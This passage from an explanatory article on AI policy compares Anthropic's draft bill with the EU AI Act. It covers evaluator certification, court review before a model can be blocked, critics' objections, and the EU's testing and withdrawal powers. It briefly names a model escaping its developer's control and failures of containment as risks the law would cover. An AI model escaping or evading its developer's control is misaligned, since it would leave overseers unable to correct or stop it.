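Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government less power. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any listed imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

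In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Common Criteria laboratories, by contrast, needed a licence, though none seems to have lost one.

The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm from blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The department would have to make its case about a danger it could hardly measure, as with any rare failure.

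Hashim also criticises the draft for overriding state laws on frontier AI while never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. If the rules became outdated, only Congress could fix them. But Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with covering automated AI research and failures of containment.

Anthropic has called the proposals sensible, but said it would revise the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough". The company has some reason to want a court involved, after the government withdrew two of its models and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Judges can protect a developer from officials who punish it for political reasons. A law could provide that protection by letting officials stop a model immediately and giving the developer a quick appeal. The public would then bear less of the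 risk while the court decided.

### The European rules

The European Union already imposes binding duties on developers of the largest models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any serious risks it finds and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

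These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. The Act leaves most testing to developers. An accompanying voluntary code asks them to use independent outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches and can't find anyone qualified.
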